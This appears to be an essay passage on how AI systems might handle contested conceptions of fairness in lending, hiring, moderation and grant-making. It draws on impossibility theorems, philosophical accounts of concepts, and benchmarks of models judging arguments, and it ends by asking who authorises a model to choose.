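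To get the middle row, the lender would have to refuse 12 more people in the second group who would have repaid, which helps nobody. To get the bottom row, it could lend to three quarters of the flagged people in the first group, chosen at random, and accept the extra defaults.

Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a tool that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk, and called the tool biased. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally accurate for both groups. Both sets of figures were correct. In the data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended, so a tool with equal precision for both groups had to have different false-alarm rates, different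 miss rates, or both. With the lender's precision and miss rate, those base rates would give false-alarm rates of about 21 percent for Black defendants and 13 percent for white defendants.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for models that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. They considered three conditions:

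- **Calibration within groups.** Of the people in each group who get a score of 30 percent, 30 percent really do default.
- **Balance for the positive class.** People who would default have the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the negative class.** People who would repay also have the same average score in both groups.

A method can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Equal base rates don't guarantee a useful method, because the simplest way to meet the conditions in that case is to give everybody the same score, which gives the lender no way to tell applicants apart. A method can come close to meeting all three conditions only if it comes close to one of these two cases. The theorem applies whether a model or a committee of loan officers produces the scores.

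The conflict these results describe can be tiny. If the base rates were 21 and 20 percent instead of 50 and 20, the lender's false-alarm rates would be 5.3 and 5 percent, and few people would object. The base rates also depend on what people choose to measure. Courts usually count a new arrest as reoffending, so if the police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, part of the gap comes from policing. Chouldechova also stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. The lender has to give something up, but the formula doesn't determine what that should be.

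### Leaving the choice to the law or the deployer

For some tasks, legislators and courts have already ruled out several options. American law generally prohibits discrimination based on race, sex, religion, national origin or age in employment, housing, lending and education, according to lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University. Lawyers distinguish *disparate treatment*, where someone treats people differently because of their group, from *disparate impact*, where a rule that doesn't mention groups disproportionately harms one of them.

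A model that has to follow the law can cite a rule that people with public authority made and that courts can correct, which is a big advantage over a conception it absorbed from web text. But legal rules are seldom specific enough to determine which row of the lender's table to choose. A lender worried about disparate impact might want to choose the bottom row, yet lending to flagged applicants in one group and refusing them in the other looks like disparate treatment. Chouldechova notes that Pennsylvania and Virginia permit risk scores in sentencing, but that permission doesn't settle whether the scores should have equal precision or equal false alarm rates across groups. Most hardship funds have no statute to consult.

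Where the law leaves a choice open, the deploying organisation can write its own definition, but many don't. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe recruiting tools that invite employers to ask for "high-potential leaders" or a "strong culture fit" and then return shortlists and scores. An employer could instead define "qualified" as having already done the job's three main tasks, in paid work or elsewhere. The employer would then know what the ranking measured, and a rejected applicant would know what to dispute.

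Written guidance makes models more consistent. When He and colleagues told their five judge models how to interpret a rule, the models disagreed less. But a definition can't anticipate every case. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that a moderation policy can define "harmful" clearly and still leave it unclear whether many posts are harmful enough to remove. They tentatively suggest giving the model a set of decided cases and asking whether a new post is more like one that stayed up or one that came down. Common-law judges work in much the same way. I think this is the most promising of Gur-Arieh and colleagues' ideas for moderation, because people who can't agree on a definition of hate speech can often agree on examples.

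The deployer also has its own interests. A lender loses much more from a default than from turning away a good customer, so it will tend to prefer a definition of fairness that places few limits on false alarms. False alarms mostly harm the refused applicants, who had no part in writing the definition.

### Running several definitions at once

A deployer that doesn't want to commit to one definition can apply several and see where the results differ. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of a moderation system that applies several paraphrases of one policy, and a deployer could easily replace the paraphrases with rival definitions. One definition of hate speech might protect only groups defined by characteristics such as religion or race, while another might protect any group. A racial slur aimed at a neighbour is hate speech under both definitions, so the model removes it. An attack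 on "woke people" is hate speech only under the second, so the model sends it to a human moderator.

Having people review only the posts on which the definitions disagree can save a lot of work. If a site gets 10,000 posts a day and the definitions agree on 97 percent of them, people have to read 300. At two minutes each, that takes ten hours, a little more than one moderator's workday. A policy team can also learn from the disputed posts which part of its policy to rewrite, for example if hundreds of them are about political groups.

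The method depends on the list of definitions, though. If every definition on it ignores sarcasm, a sarcastic attack will never count as a split case. The moderator also needs some conception of hate speech to decide the cases they receive. The improvement is that the moderator can give reasons, and a user can complain to somebody about those reasons.

It works less well for the lender, because a false-alarm rate describes a whole year of decisions, not a single application. The lender could use two cut-off scores, one for equal precision and one for equal false alarms, and send everyone who scores between them to a loan officer. But an officer who judges those people one at a time will produce a combination of error rates over the year that nobody chose, and Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem applies to the officer's judgments too.

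### Committing to the conception with the best arguments

The remaining option is for the model or its developer to work out which conception is best and use it. Philosophers have developed serious methods for doing this, though people tend to dismiss the idea as arrogant.

Ronald Dworkin developed an account of how to judge conceptions in *Law's Empire* (1986). He imagined a community with rules of courtesy that require, for example, peasants to take off their hats to nobles. At first people just follow the rules. Then they start to think that courtesy has a point, perhaps showing respect to those who deserve it, and that what it requires depends on that point. Someone might now argue that peasants needn't take off their hats to a lazy noble, or that people should take off their hats to an old labourer. Dworkin thought that justice and law are *interpretive* concepts of this kind. A conception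 of one of them proposes what the point of the practice is. It must *fit* most of what people in the practice already do, and it must *justify* the practice by showing it as the best it can be.

Suppose an agent runs the hardship fund, and past grants went to students who had lost a job or had a sick parent, never to anyone for good marks. The agent can set aside a conception based on academic promise because it fits these grants badly. Two conceptions based on need may fit equally well, one that ignores how the student became poor and one that excludes students who caused their own trouble. If a student who has gambled away a term's rent then applies, the past grants don't settle the case, and the agent has to ask which conception makes the fund a better institution. It might argue that the fund exists to keep students enrolled, and that a student who gambled is as likely to drop out as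 one who was robbed.

This method is weak when the practice itself is bad. A conception that fits a bank's lending history will also fit the bank's prejudices. Dworkin allowed interpreters to reject parts of a practice as mistakes, but if most of the history is a mistake, little remains for a conception to fit.

Sally Haslanger's approach gives less weight to history and asks what we want a concept for. Rudolph, Shech and Tamir, in *Bias, Machine Learning, and Conceptual Engineering*, explain her distinction between an *operative concept*, the one people apply, and a *target concept*, the one they would do better to use. Getting speakers to adopt the target concept is a separate, practical task, and the whole process is called conceptual engineering. Campaigners engaged in it when they argued for a concept of rape that includes assault by a spouse. Dworkin's test of fit might have counted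 against them at first, since courts had long excluded such cases, but someone looking only at purposes could immediately say that the exclusion defeated the concept's purpose.

An employer might find from its old shortlists that "qualified" has in practice meant "went to one of five universities". If the purpose is to find people who will do the job well, that is a poor concept, and the employer can replace it. But people can also disagree about the purpose. A bank wants a concept of a fair loan that keeps defaults low, and applicants want one that gives reliable people credit. Brun would have theorists revise their principles and their judgments about cases until the two support each other, a process called *reflective equilibrium*. This is a sensible way to test purposes as well as definitions, but two careful people can still reach different equilibria.

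Rudolph and colleagues think language models could help revise concepts. They argue that a concept has both a definition and a *prototype*, a picture of the typical case. People may all define "doctor" without mentioning sex and still picture a man, and a model trained on their text will tend to connect "she" with a nurse rather than a doctor. Models can therefore expose a prototype that people would deny having, but they can also exaggerate it. In one set of images, cooking was 33 percent more likely to involve women than men, and a model trained on those images increased the disparity to 68 percent.

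Retraining a model to remove such a pattern might then gradually change how its users picture doctors. But Rudolph and colleagues insist that somebody must first decide which patterns count as objectionable bias, because "unbiased" doesn't describe one neutral state. Similarly, a model can show what an employer has meant by "qualified", but whether the employer should have meant that is a question for argument.

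### Whether models can judge the arguments

A developer who wanted a model to choose by argument would need to know whether it can tell good arguments from bad ones. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) built a test of this in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. They collected position texts on subjects such as ethics, politics and AI safety, along with 951 critiques of them. They rated each critique by hand for how central the attacked point is, how strongly the critique attacks it, and whether the critique's claims are correct and clear. They reason that people who disagree about utilitarianism can often agree that a particular objection to it is weak, even though nobody can look up whether utilitarianism is true.

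One position text contains a supposed derivation of a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because reporting somebody's moral belief is not making a moral claim. The three human raters gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. A better critique is that the hidden "ought" is in the premise that all her beliefs are true, and the raters scored it between 0.95 and 1.

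The researchers score models in two ways, and lower is better on both. One counts how often a model puts two critiques of the same position in the wrong order, with more weight on worse mistakes. The other is a weighted average of the differences between two sets of ratings. On the critiques that both Cooper and Oesterheld had rated, this average difference from Cooper's ratings was 0.139 for Oesterheld and 0.208 for GPT-5, the best model at the time. Models have improved since. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) enlarged the dataset to 1,461 arguments and combined it with tests of logical consistency and decision theory. Claude Opus 5 scored 73.6 on the combined index in August 2026. The researchers think the highest realistic score is about 91. The ceiling on the argument test alone is about 85 because, as Epoch AI explains, that score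 is the correlation with the experts' overall ratings, times 100, and the experts don't agree perfectly with each other.

The best models now judge such arguments decently, and the researchers expect them to approach the ceiling on the argument test in about a year. The most encouraging result for contested concepts comes from a smaller exercise in which four to six people rated the same 52 critiques and then discussed them for seven or eight hours. Only three large disagreements remained. Raters largely agreed on the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views about whether its conclusion was true. A model with the same skill could tell the hardship fund's trustees that an objection to need-based grants is weak without saying that need is the right basis.

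But the "right" ratings come mostly from Cooper, who rated nearly all the arguments. The other raters were colleagues, who may share many intuitions. They admit that different raters might have produced different results, and one of the three lasting disagreements was about how compelling an intuition was. This matters more for fairness than for Aunt Dahlia's argument, which contains a logical error that anyone can learn to see.

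Judging each argument correctly also doesn't settle which conception to choose. Two trustees could agree that the laziness objection to need and the bad-luck objection to promise are both moderately strong, and still vote differently. The model then has to apply the chosen conception to real applicants, which is a separate skill. In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on applying a moral principle to reach a verdict. They traced many of the low scores to the output format and the way they had framed the task. This suggests the models reason better than those scores indicate, but a deployer's prompt may have the same faults.

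### Who authorised the choice

Even if a model found the conception of fairness with the best arguments, a student whom the fund rejected could accept its reasoning and still ask who gave it the right to decide. Elected legislators and university-appointed trustees have the authority to settle what counts as fair for other people. Being good at philosophy does not by itself give a person that authority, and it is hard to see why it should give it to a model.

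Gur-Arieh and colleagues press this objection further. They see disagreement between judge models as a sign that reasonable people differ about the rule, whereas He et al. treat it as a problem to reduce. Gur-Arieh and colleagues would worry more if all the models agreed, because a contested choice would then look like a fact. On this view, better arguments could make matters worse by making people less likely to notice that anyone had made a choice.

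Refusing to choose a conception also has consequences. If a moderation model declines to define hate speech, the post stays up, as it would under the narrowest definition. If a lender's model declines to pick an error rate to equalise, the lender keeps using its old cut-off, with whatever error rates that produces. If an agent that awards grants sends none until the trustees agree on what counts as need, a student whose rent is due on Friday may lose their room.

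This reply correctly shows that somebody has to choose, but it doesn't show that the model should, as its defenders want. Often the model can leave the decision to someone else with little trouble. A recruiter can wait ten minutes while the assistant asks what "qualified" means, so asking is clearly better than choosing, however good the assistant's arguments are. The reply is strongest when waiting does real damage and nobody with the authority to decide is available.

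Even then, the model can limit how much it decides. Gur-Arieh and colleagues mention judges who practise *minimalism*, settling only the dispute in front of them and leaving the larger question open. An agent could likewise pay the student's rent on the basis of need, explain that choice to the trustees, and ask them to set the rule before the next round. A student whom it turned down could then appeal to the trustees, arguing either that the agent had misjudged the facts or that need was the wrong criterion.
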